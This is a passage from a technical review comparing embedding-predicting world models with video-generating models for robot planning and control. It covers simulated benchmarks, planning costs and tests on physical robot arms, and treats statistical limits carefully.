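| Cosmos Policy, random | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos Policy, video generator | 97.3% | 56.0% |
| LaLa-Policy, random | 94.1% | 55.5% |
| LaLa-Policy, language model | 95.7% | 56.8% |
| LaLa-Policy, LaLa-World | 97.7% | 57.3% |

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks. The differences between the two best policies are within sampling error, given 2,000 test episodes on LIBERO and 1,200 on RoboCasa. Pretraining as a world model raised both policies' scores by similar amounts, about three points on LIBERO and two on RoboCasa. Learning to predict embeddings therefore seems to prepare a network for control about as well as learning to generate video.

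The two policies were pretrained on different data, and LaLa-Policy adds a separate diffusion network to generate actions. Song and colleagues also removed Cosmos Policy's predictions of future joint readings and future reward, so that both policies would predict the same kinds of things. This simplified version succeeded in 56.0% of RoboCasa trials, compared with the 67.1% reported for the original. LaLa-Policy has matched only the simplified version.

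LaLa-Policy was 5.2 times faster than Cosmos Policy on LIBERO and 5.5 times faster on RoboCasa, where it needed 2.12 seconds of computation per episode compared with 11.71. Part of this speedup could come from other differences between the two. Cosmos Policy has a larger network, and it runs much faster with a single denoising step, with almost no drop in success rate on RoboCasa.

### Limited and poor data

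Most of these comparisons use models trained on the full dataset, so they show which model does better with that amount of data but not how much each one needs. Terver and colleagues varied the amount, training DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and their own model on 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the recordings for the same number of steps. More data generally improved planning, and on Wall and DROID the improvement showed no clear sign of levelling off. A pretrained encoder evidently doesn't remove the need for robot data, because the predictor still has to learn what actions do. None of the three models predicts images, so the test can't show whether an image-predicting model would need more data.

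*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) tests the effect of poor data. It introduced PLDM, which plans with MPPI, a relative of CEM that averages the sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes. In a task with two rooms and a door, PLDM succeeded 79.6% of the time after training on good recordings. When no recording showed the agent passing through the door, the rate fell to 34.4%.

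Those recordings contain no example of the whole journey. A planner can still combine what it has learned about movement in each room, but no recording covers the doorway, so it has to rely on predictions there. Terver and colleagues summarize the paper's wider finding as PLDM generalizing better, especially from poor recordings, than goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to reach any given goal. This advantage could come from using any world model, since one trained to predict images might also be able to combine separate journeys.

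Data from other environments can sometimes make up for a shortage of data from the target environment. Song and colleagues' LaLa-World averaged 60.2 over six benchmarks with one predictor trained on all the data, and 54.5 with a separate predictor for each environment. The gain was largest in RoboCasa, which was not in the training data. Success at placing objects there rose from 31.2% with a predictor trained only on DROID to 46.9% with the shared one. In PointMaze, however, the shared predictor lowered success from 66.7% to 56.2%.

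Ordinary images and videos added less, raising the average over five benchmarks from 59.3 to 61.6, which is within the margin of error. Their clearest benefit was robustness to wording. When the researchers rephrased the actions, for example by replacing "move the gripper" with "shift the robot hand", the score fell to 52.5 for the model trained only on control data but stayed at 61.0 for the model also trained on images and video.

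## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good planning

Training a world model lowers its prediction error, but a planner needs the model to rank action sequences correctly. Suppose one plan would leave a block 2 centimetres from its goal and another would leave it 4 centimetres away. A model that overestimates both distances by 10 centimetres predicts 12 and 14, so the planner still picks the better plan. A second model overestimates the first distance by only 1.5 centimetres and underestimates the second by the same amount. It predicts 3.5 and 2.5, so the planner picks the worse plan.

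*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. Training optimizes the model's predictions, but the controller pursues a different objective, so better predictions don't necessarily improve the controller's performance. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. The argument applies to models that predict images and to models that predict embeddings.

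### Better images and better control

*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) introduced VP2, which tests video prediction models by using them to plan. It covers 13 categories of robot task in two simulated environments. Standard image metrics, both pixel-by-pixel and perceptual, could correlate poorly with success at these tasks. In a comparison of five models, larger models and more data seemed to help somewhat, and better uncertainty estimates might also help.

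A year later, the video model *iVideoGPT* (2024) beat all earlier models by a large margin on two of VP2's tasks, but its average score only matched that of the strongest earlier model. Its developers attributed one weak result partly to the benchmark's reward, so control scores can be flawed too.

*World-in-World* (2025) tests newer video generators in a closed loop, where an agent proposes actions, simulates them with the generator, revises its plan and then acts. More training data and more computation at decision time both improved the generators' results. Across four tasks, the paper found large gaps between visual quality and task success. Similarly, among Nilaksh and colleagues' large models, the one with the best images didn't have the highest success rate. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, concludes that consistent ranking is more informative than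 pixel accuracy.

### LeWorldModel's planning gap

In Two-Room, LeWorldModel's embeddings encode the agent's position as clearly as PLDM's do. A linear probe recovers the position far more accurately from either model's embeddings than from DINO-WM's features (a correlation of 0.996 against 0.824). Yet in tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals, while the other models reached 97 to 100%. Maes and colleagues infer that the lower success rate doesn't come from the encoder but may come from the predictor or the planning procedure.

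Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retested LeWorldModel's released weights. The model reached 84% of goals taken from 25 steps later in a recording, but only 14% of goals from 100 steps later, even with three times as many steps to act. Singh also compared three trained models whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. More accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate one was by far the best on distant goals. The other two ended up farther from those goals than an agent acting at random.

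In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline on manipulation tasks. They compared LeWorldModel with LeWAM, an embedding model that also learns to propose actions. Each trial began at the start of a recording, and the goal was an image from 25 to 100 steps later. In the Scene tasks, a robot arm handles a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons. In the Puzzle tasks, it presses buttons in a grid.

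| Task | Model | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 68.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Push-T | LeWAM | 94.7% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Cube | LeWAM | 100% | 88.0% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| Scene | LeWorldModel | 44.7% | 31.3% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Scene | LeWAM | 82.7% | 73.3% | 65.3% | 56.0% |
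| Puzzle | LeWorldModel | 10.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Puzzle | LeWAM | 74.0% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

### Errors that grow along a rollout

One common explanation is that prediction errors compound. Each prediction in a rollout adds a new error and also carries forward the old ones, possibly enlarged. If every prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies earlier errors by at most $L$, the error after $H$ predictions is at most

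$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

With $L = 1.2$, this is about $7\varepsilon$ after five predictions and $187\varepsilon$ after 20.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this error in *Beyond the Next Step* by making fewer, longer predictions. Their model, VLWM, keeps LeWorldModel's encoder design but takes one to five blocks of actions as input and predicts the embedding after the last one. Training starts with one block and gradually adds longer sequences, because starting with all lengths was less stable. On goals 100 steps away, VLWM raised the success rate from 36% to 68% in Two-Room, from 42% to 50% on Cube, and from 8% to 12% on Push-T.

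These figures use whichever way of dividing up the rollout worked best for each task and distance. On average, VLWM then leads LeWorldModel by 13 percentage points. With the best single way of dividing up the rollout used throughout, the average lead is 9 points.

However, compounding errors can't explain the whole gain. The planner searches only 25 steps ahead even when the goal is 100 steps away, so LeWorldModel never chains more than five predictions before it scores a plan. VLWM's longer predictions also change what its encoder learns, and this may be why it does better on distant goals.

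*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured how prediction errors compound in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. After five predictions, the error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. After 15 predictions, or 75 steps, it was still only 19%. Yet the same model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and only 26% of goals 100 steps away. In Two-Room, at least, the planner failed for some reason other than inaccurate prediction.

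### What distance between embeddings leaves out

The standard planning cost assumes that states closer to the goal have embeddings closer to the goal's embedding. Singh checked this by encoding pairs of positions in Two-Room:

| True distance between positions | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

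When the goal is more than about 80 units away, the value the planner minimizes barely changes with distance, and past 120 units it falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can count as progress. Of 37 failed trials with distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

SIGReg may help explain the plateau, because two independent points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart, give or take about one. Once two positions are far enough apart for their embeddings to be unrelated, the distance between the embeddings barely depends on the distance between the positions. But SIGReg can't be the only cause, because the embedding distance kept rising in two other models that Singh trained with it. Those models reached 66% and 80% of the distant goals. They also used a shorter history and different action inputs,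 so it isn't clear which change helped.

Straight-line distance also ignores walls. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall can be close together even if the only route between them goes through a distant door. Singh therefore tried two other costs without retraining the encoder or predictor. One reads positions from the embeddings and measures the distance between them. The other is a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording. The middle column shows how much more each cost charges for crossing the wall than for covering the same distance within a room:

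| Planning cost | Extra charge for crossing the wall | Success at 100 steps, Singh's model | Success at 100 steps, released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 24% | 98% | 34% |

Changing only the cost function made Singh's model as successful at 100 steps as it was at 25. The step-counting cost predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the position cost, but it leads to better plans because it accounts for the wall.

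It did worse than the position cost on the released model, whose predictor is less accurate. Singh first trained the step-counting network only on embeddings of real frames, but a planner applies it to predicted embeddings. On the released model, the network's average error rose from 10.4 steps on real embeddings to 18.0 on predicted ones. Training on both kinds removed most of that gap, but success still reached only 34%. All these results come from one simple environment and one training run per model.

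Other groups have found that time-based planning costs help more widely. Yu (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, trained such a cost on top of a frozen LeWorldModel and raised its average success on four navigation and manipulation benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* learns a cost from the order of frames in recordings. Planning with it raised success in Two-Room from 97.4% to 100%. On Cube, using the cost only in training and planning with ordinary embedding distance worked better, with a gain of 14.2 percentage points over LeWorldModel. The number of steps to a goal therefore seems most useful as a planning cost when the difficulty is finding a route.

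### Good results with an unreliable score

A planner can succeed often even if it scores action sequences poorly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested this by executing the action sequences generated during searches with DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Choosing sequences by embedding distance worked better than choosing at random, but it often missed one that would have succeeded. In PointMaze, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the sequence with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to work than a random one from the same group. By then CEM has narrowed its search, so the remaining sequences may all be similar. A wide search and frequent replanning made up for much of the score's unreliability.

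However, a wide search also finds the model's mistakes. If 9,000 sequences were equally good and their scores contained independent random errors, the best score would be too favourable by nearly four standard deviations. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that minimizing embedding distance doesn't keep a plan close to the recorded data, so the search can settle on unusual actions for which the model wrongly predicts success.

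The test can also be too easy. Fu and colleagues found that, under the usual rules for Cube, an arm that never moves succeeds in 42.7% of trials with goals 25 steps away, because success depends only on the cube's position. Requiring the correct gripper position too cuts this to 2.7%. DINO-WM's 48% success rate on Cube with a limited compute budget was therefore only about 5 percentage points higher than that of an arm that never moves.

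### Scoring a moment the robot never reaches

A planner that looks 25 steps ahead may execute only five of those steps before planning again. If it scores each plan only by the predicted state after step 25, it is scoring a state 20 steps after the robot stops following that plan. Suppose the goal is ten steps away. A plan that waits for 15 steps and then moves to the goal gets a perfect score. The robot waits for five steps, plans again, and may choose to wait again.

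Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied this problem in models like LeWorldModel. Scoring the last state the robot will reach before replanning restored performance on Push-T and in Two-Room. Adding up scores along the whole plan helped on a broader set of tasks. Replanning before the plan is finished can't explain the 87% that Maes and colleagues reported in Two-Room, because their robot executes all 25 steps before it plans again.

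Better timing wasn't enough on Far Door, a version of Two-Room designed to mislead a planner. The best single-number objective reached 26.5% success, while choosing waypoints and using a local controller to move between them reached 78.8 to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so the recordings may have contributed as much to these results as the world model did.

### Scoring a goal by its likelihood

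Choosing plans by their squared distance to the goal works badly when the same actions can have several outcomes. Suppose the goal is at position 0. Plan A ends at 0 or 10 with equal probability, while plan B always ends at 4. A predictor trained on squared error forecasts the average outcome of each plan, which is 5 for plan A and 4 for plan B. The planner chooses plan B because its forecast is closer to the goal, even though plan B never reaches the goal and plan A reaches it half the time.

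*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* replaces the distance with a score based on the predictor's own training task. Its model, S-JEPA, learns to recover a clean future embedding from a noisy one, given the current frames and a sequence of actions. To score actions $a$ for a goal embedding $g$, the planner adds noise $\epsilon$ to the goal and measures how well the network $f$ recovers it:

$$g_\tau = \sqrt{\alpha_\tau}\,g + \sqrt{1-\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon, \qquad E(a \mid g) = \sum_\tau \lambda_\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert f(g_\tau, \tau, a) - g\rVert^2.$$

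Here $\tau$ is the noise level, $\alpha_\tau$ sets how much of the goal remains visible, and $\lambda_\tau$ is a weight. With almost pure noise, the network can only predict the average future, as RAEv2 does in a single step, so the score becomes the ordinary squared distance. With less noise, the network can pick out the goal if the actions can lead to it. Summing the score over all noise levels with the right weights gives a bound on how likely the actions are to lead to the goal. S-JEPA approximates this sum with two noise levels, each of which takes one pass per action sequence instead of a rollout.

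In one test, a wall had two identical openings, and only one of them was open in each episode. Planning with the likelihood score reached 86% of goals, compared with 42% for the same network using only the highest noise level and 38% for DINO-WM. When the same opening was always open, the likelihood score did no better than distance, but its advantage grew as the outcome became less certain. On the ordinary Push-T and Wall tasks, S-JEPA succeeded slightly less often than DINO-WM (90% against 92% on both tasks) but planned much faster, finishing the Push-T test in 50 minutes compared with 7.7 hours for DINO-WM.

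S-JEPA also did better on CALVIN, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Given a goal image, it completed 46% of 1,011 trials, while a model that was trained with squared error and planned using distance completed 27%. With the distance score, S-JEPA's network completed 32%, so 14 of the 19 percentage points came from changing the score and five from changing the training.

On a real robot arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for the squared-error model that used distance as its score. Both models used a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and learned from 29,500 recordings of other robots plus 200 from this arm. S-JEPA did better on all five tasks: reaching, pushing, opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking up an object. The models differed in both the predictor's training and the score, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. S-JEPA completed 94 trials when it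 received typed instructions instead of goal images.

The likelihood score can also be used with reconstruction latents. The same paper applied it to the released version of Navigation World Models, which runs diffusion on these latents, without further training the model. With one goal image, the trajectory error was 1.12, close to the original planner's 1.107, but each plan took 4.5 seconds instead of 188. Some of the speed advantage claimed for embeddings may therefore come from comparing them with generative models that plan inefficiently.

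### Proposing better actions

A good predictor and a good score don't help if the search never tries a useful action. This is likely in tasks that require contact, such as moving a block. If none of the sampled sequences touches the block, it stays still in all of them, and the score can't show which sequence came closest to moving it. In Transport, a task for two robot arms, every action has 14 numbers, so a 25-step plan has 350. CEM begins with 300 random sequences, and few of them are likely to make the right contact.

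LeWAM learns from recordings which actions tend to lead towards a goal. In eight steps, its action network turns random noise into a short series of actions. The world model predicts the result, the network proposes more actions from there, and the process repeats until the plan is long enough. The planner generates several plans this way, adjusts them by gradient descent on the embedding distance, and keeps the one with the lowest distance. A small penalty keeps the adjusted plans close to the original proposals.

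Across ten tasks, mostly with goals 25 steps away, LeWAM averaged 93.5% success and LeWorldModel 50.9%. The gap was largest on Transport, where LeWAM reached 83.3% and LeWorldModel 2.8%. LeWAM still scores plans by embedding distance, so a better search can improve planning a lot without changing how plans are scored.

But much of this success comes from imitating the recordings. On four of the tasks, LeWAM's action network succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning, and planning raised this to 91.5%. The network also receives the number of steps left to the goal, which LeWorldModel's planner doesn't. When Fu and colleagues removed the proposals and planned with CEM, LeWAM's predictor did better than LeWorldModel's on Cube (86.0% against 63.8%) but worse on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%). They didn't repeat this test at 100 steps, so it isn't clear how much of LeWAM's advantage on distant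 goals comes from the proposals.

### Do embeddings suit long horizons?

LeWorldModel's results don't support the general claim that embeddings are well suited to distant goals, and Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation. Small predictions reduce the computation needed for long rollouts, and leaving out irrelevant detail could reduce errors, but the planner still has to search over more numbers when the plan is longer. A 25-step Push-T plan has 50 numbers to choose, and a 100-step plan has 200.

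Singh's 98% success rate in Two-Room shows that embeddings can support planning over 100 steps when the cost function reflects the route to the goal, but the task only involves moving a dot in two dimensions. LeWAM averaged 46.2% success at 100 steps on the four manipulation tasks in the horizon sweep, and its success on Puzzle was close to zero.

Planning also depends on how far ahead a model learns to predict. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* tested whether the score ranked a recorded action above small variations of it. When trained on futures up to half a second ahead, S-JEPA ranked the recorded action near the top for goals half a second away, but no better than chance for goals two seconds away. The model that used embedding distance failed in the same way. When trained on futures up to two seconds ahead, both models ranked the recorded action among the top few percent for both sets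 of goals.

None of these experiments tested an image-predicting model on the same goals at increasing distances, so they can't show whether embedding predictions lose less accuracy over long horizons than image predictions do. A fair test would also need to give both models the same kind of cost function and action proposals, because changing those shifted LeWorldModel's results by far more than most of the differences in results between prediction targets.

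## Results on physical robots

Almost all of these planning results come from simulators or recorded data. Tests on physical robots are slower because someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt, so they include far fewer trials. With ten trials, a robot that succeeds half the time in the long run will score between 20% and 80% in about 98% of tests, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two systems can easily be due to chance.

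### V-JEPA 2-AC in two unfamiliar laboratories

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a robot world model in two stages. They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The model had to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the targets. This stage used no robot actions and no image loss.

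In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings from DROID. The recordings show people steering a Franka arm, a common research robot, by remote control. The researchers call this data unlabelled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or marks for success and failure. But every frame comes with the position, orientation and gripper opening of the robot's hand, and the change in these values from one frame to the next serves as the action.

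The predictor's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1 + \lVert \tilde z_3 - z_3 \rVert_1.$$

In the first part, each prediction $\hat z_{k+1}$ starts from the embeddings of real frames. In the second part, the model predicts the third frame's embedding $\tilde z_3$ from its own prediction of the second frame's embedding, which prepares it for rollouts. Each target is a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. That makes 360,448 numbers per frame, nearly twice the 196,608 in the image itself.

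The planner chooses each action by running CEM for ten rounds, with 800 candidates per round, and keeping the best ten from each. It plans only one action ahead and replans after every action. Each action moves the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.

Assran and colleagues tested this on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. For comparison they used Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained on more than a million robot recordings, and fine-tuned it on all of DROID. Each percentage in the table comes from ten trials:

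| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, lab 1 | Octo, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Pick and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

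The pick-and-place results depend on three goal photographs given to the robot, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. It looks only one action ahead, so a photograph of the final position alone wouldn't lead it to move towards the object before moving the object. These results therefore provide little evidence about the long rollouts on which planners in simulation often fail.

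The results are noisy. Across both laboratories, the robot picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials, but in the grasping task it gripped the box in only 5 of 20. Both tasks require gripping the box, so the scores must depend heavily on the details of each task or on chance.

### Sensitivity to the camera

V-JEPA 2-AC receives commands such as "move 5 centimetres along the x-axis" and must infer from a single picture which way the x-axis points. The robot's base would show this, but it is often outside the frame. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well, and kept it for all their experiments. The setup therefore required manual adjustment, even though the model had no training data from either laboratory.

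They then measured the problem by moving the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees away from the robot's base. At each position they recorded 201 steps of random arm movement and looked for the action that, according to the model, best explained each pair of consecutive frames. The inferred directions were rotated from the true ones, and the size of the rotation changed almost linearly with the camera's angle. The average error was about 1.6 centimetres for movements of about 5 centimetres.

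Replanning partly compensates for this error. In three reaching tests the hand always ended within 4 centimetres of its goal, though it took a less direct route. Since the error is mostly a rotation, a robot could also measure it by making random movements and then correct for it, but Assran and colleagues didn't do this in their tests. A video generator given the same single picture and commands would have to infer the same axis, so the ambiguity isn't specific to embeddings.

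### Planning with Cosmos

In the second laboratory, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a seven-billion-parameter video generator from NVIDIA. It runs diffusion on reconstruction latents and was trained on 20 million hours of video before they fine-tuned it on DROID. Both planners used CEM on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and planned one action ahead. Both scored candidate actions by comparing predicted latents with the goal's latent, so neither had to decode an image.

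| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the predictor | 7 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Candidates per round | 80 | 800 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Each success rate again comes from ten trials. In total, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 31 of 50 trials and Cosmos in 10 of 50, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 actions, so planning a whole attempt takes more than an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

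V-JEPA 2-AC took a fifteenth of the time Cosmos did while evaluating ten times as many candidates, so each prediction was about 150 times faster, at roughly 2 milliseconds compared with 300. Cosmos has 23 times as many parameters, which could account for most of that difference. The remaining factor of six or seven could come from repeated denoising steps, but Assran and colleagues don't report how many Cosmos used. The choice of prediction target doesn't determine the size of the network or the number of steps. *Cosmos Policy*, for example, uses a smaller Cosmos model and can generate actions in a single step.

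The success rates have several possible explanations too. The planner searched fewer candidates with Cosmos, and nobody ran V-JEPA 2-AC with the same 80 to test how much the larger search contributed. Assran and colleagues also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and they had to change its learning rate and noise level before it used the current frame properly. A team that specialized in video generators might have got better results with it.

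Another likely cause is the score, which does relate to the prediction target. Using a single camera, Nilaksh and colleagues could infer a robot's movement much more accurately from V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings than from reconstruction latents. If distance between Cosmos's latents mostly reflects lighting and texture, a planner that minimizes it will choose poor actions even when the predicted video is good. That would explain why Cosmos did well at reaching, where the whole arm moves, and badly with objects. But this would only count against using plain distance with reconstruction latents, and a planner could use a different score.

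### RoboJEPA and larger predictors

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors with 22 million to eight billion parameters on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC came in one size. The training data, drawn from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, contains 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. Each model predicts the next frame's embeddings in one pass.

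They found that the prediction error on unseen scenes follows a simple formula:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $L$ is the average error over nine predicted steps, and $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The formula was fitted only to models with up to two billion parameters, but it predicted the errors of the two larger models on DROID to within 0.0006 on average. With the published constants, raising $C$ from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ lowers $L$ from roughly 0.29 to 0.23. Since $E$ is 0.22, more computation would bring little further improvement with this training method.

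The estimate of $E$ fell when Zholus and colleagues finished training with rollouts of ten steps instead of two and with some images at higher resolution. On a simulated planning task in which the arm has to go around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones when both were trained on short rollouts. After training on long rollouts, performance rose fairly steadily with computation.

All these models learned from the same recordings, so the experiments show the effect of a larger predictor or longer training, but not how many hours of robot data a given skill requires. Zholus and colleagues think that models can learn little more from these recordings, and that further progress will probably require more varied robot data.

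For the hardware tests they used one Franka arm with a camera to its left and another on its wrist. The robot received a single photograph of the final state, with no intermediate goals. CEM searched over 4,096 sequences of five actions in each of at least ten rounds, or about 200,000 predictions per plan, and the robot executed two actions before planning again. Spread over many GPUs, this took several seconds with the largest model. The table gives success rates, along with those of two policies, $\pi_0$-FAST and $\pi_{0.5}$, that follow written instructions and have no world model:

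| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| RoboJEPA, 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
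| $\pi_0$-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues report 30 trials per task for each RoboJEPA model and 50 for each policy. However, 30 trials can't produce a success rate of 2% or 24%. All the lifting rates are possible with 50 trials.

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. The smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while the larger ones could recover from a bad first attempt. The trend was much weaker for pick-and-place. The eight-billion-parameter model succeeded in about 8 of 30 trials, no better than the model a quarter of its size, and both did worse than the two policies. The policies may have scored low on lifting because instructions to lift something are rare in DROID, which they were trained on.

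RoboJEPA's 27% is also well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80%, although it had far more robot data and a much larger predictor. But the tasks are hardly comparable, because V-JEPA 2-AC was given intermediate photographs to follow. RoboJEPA's planner also kept the hand at a fixed angle, so these trials don't test whether its embeddings preserve orientation, a detail that smaller embedding models tend to lose. The study didn't include a generative model.

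### Video generators that act directly

In 2026, the strongest results for video generators on physical robots came from world action models, which generate future video and the robot's actions together. The robot then carries out those actions. A world action model usually doesn't compare alternatives, so it needs only one prediction, while a planner needs thousands.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a world model with 14 billion parameters that predicts reconstruction latents. It was built from Wan2.1, a video generator trained on web video. Given a written instruction and recent camera images, it denoises the latents of future frames together with the matching actions. After the robot moves, real images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the predicted video don't build up.

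For AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of remote-controlled work in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. They tested the model on four of these robots, each in a different environment, with objects that weren't in the training data. Their measure is task progress, which gives partial credit:

| Test | Trials per model | DreamZero | Best policy without video prediction |
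|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 tasks from the training data | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

The Franka tests used a separate DreamZero model trained on DROID. New tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. These results include partial credit, so they look better than they would on a stricter measure. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero completed the task in 9 of 40 trials (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 for the best alternative.

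Most of DreamZero's failures began in the generated video. If the video showed the hand closing beside the object, the robot closed its hand there too. Ye and colleagues conclude that a better video generator would directly improve the robot, whereas the weak link between image quality and planning success in other studies would suggest the opposite. The two findings are compatible, because DreamZero's video determines the actions instead of helping to rank them. The robot's success depends on whether the video shows the right movement, which standard measures of image quality may not capture.

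A simple implementation of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce a set of actions. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware by reusing intermediate results, spreading the work over two GPUs, lowering numerical precision and cutting denoising from 16 steps to one. The model can now update its plan about seven times a second. Each update contains 48 actions, which the robot executes at 30 per second while the model computes the next update. On H100s, without the final cut to one denoising step, an update takes about 0.6 seconds.

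DreamZero, a generative model with 14 billion parameters, can control a robot in real time, while V-JEPA 2-AC, with a far smaller predictor, needs 16 seconds per action. This reverses the speed ranking from the Cosmos comparison. DreamZero ran on much more powerful hardware, but the main reason for the difference is that V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions to search for each action. Embedding models can also skip this search, as LaLa-Policy does.

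*Cosmos Policy* reports results on ALOHA, a tabletop robot with two arms, after training on 185 demonstrations. The four tasks were putting named objects on a plate, folding a shirt, collecting sweets in a bowl and putting a sweet into a resealable bag. The average score over 101 trials was 93.6, again with partial credit. The controller issues 25 commands a second, in two-second blocks.

The researchers also tried planning on difficult starting positions for the two hardest tasks. It raised the average score by 12.5 points, but the robot needed about five seconds of computation for every two seconds of movement. Planning also needed more data, because the demonstrations contained only successes and the model sometimes failed to foresee mistakes such as losing hold of the bag. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 648 recorded attempts, more than three times the number of demonstrations,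 before using it to compare actions.

### How much data the robots really needed

V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot data is the best-known figure in support of the claim that predicting embeddings takes less data. But for every hour of robot data, the encoder had learned from more than 16,000 hours of video. The same is true of its rivals, which also began with large amounts of video:

| System | Data before robot training | Robot data | Hardware tests |
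|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | 2 laboratories, 10 trials per task in each |
| Cosmos as a planner | 20 million hours of video | DROID | 1 laboratory, 10 trials per task |
| RoboJEPA | Video, through V-JEPA 2.1 | 6,692 hours | 1 arm, 30 or more trials per task |
| DreamZero | Web video, through Wan2.1 | About 500 hours, or DROID | 4 AgiBot robots, 160 trials; Franka arm, 80 trials |
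| *Cosmos Policy* | Video, through Cosmos-Predict2 | 185 demonstrations | 1 two-armed platform, 101 trials |

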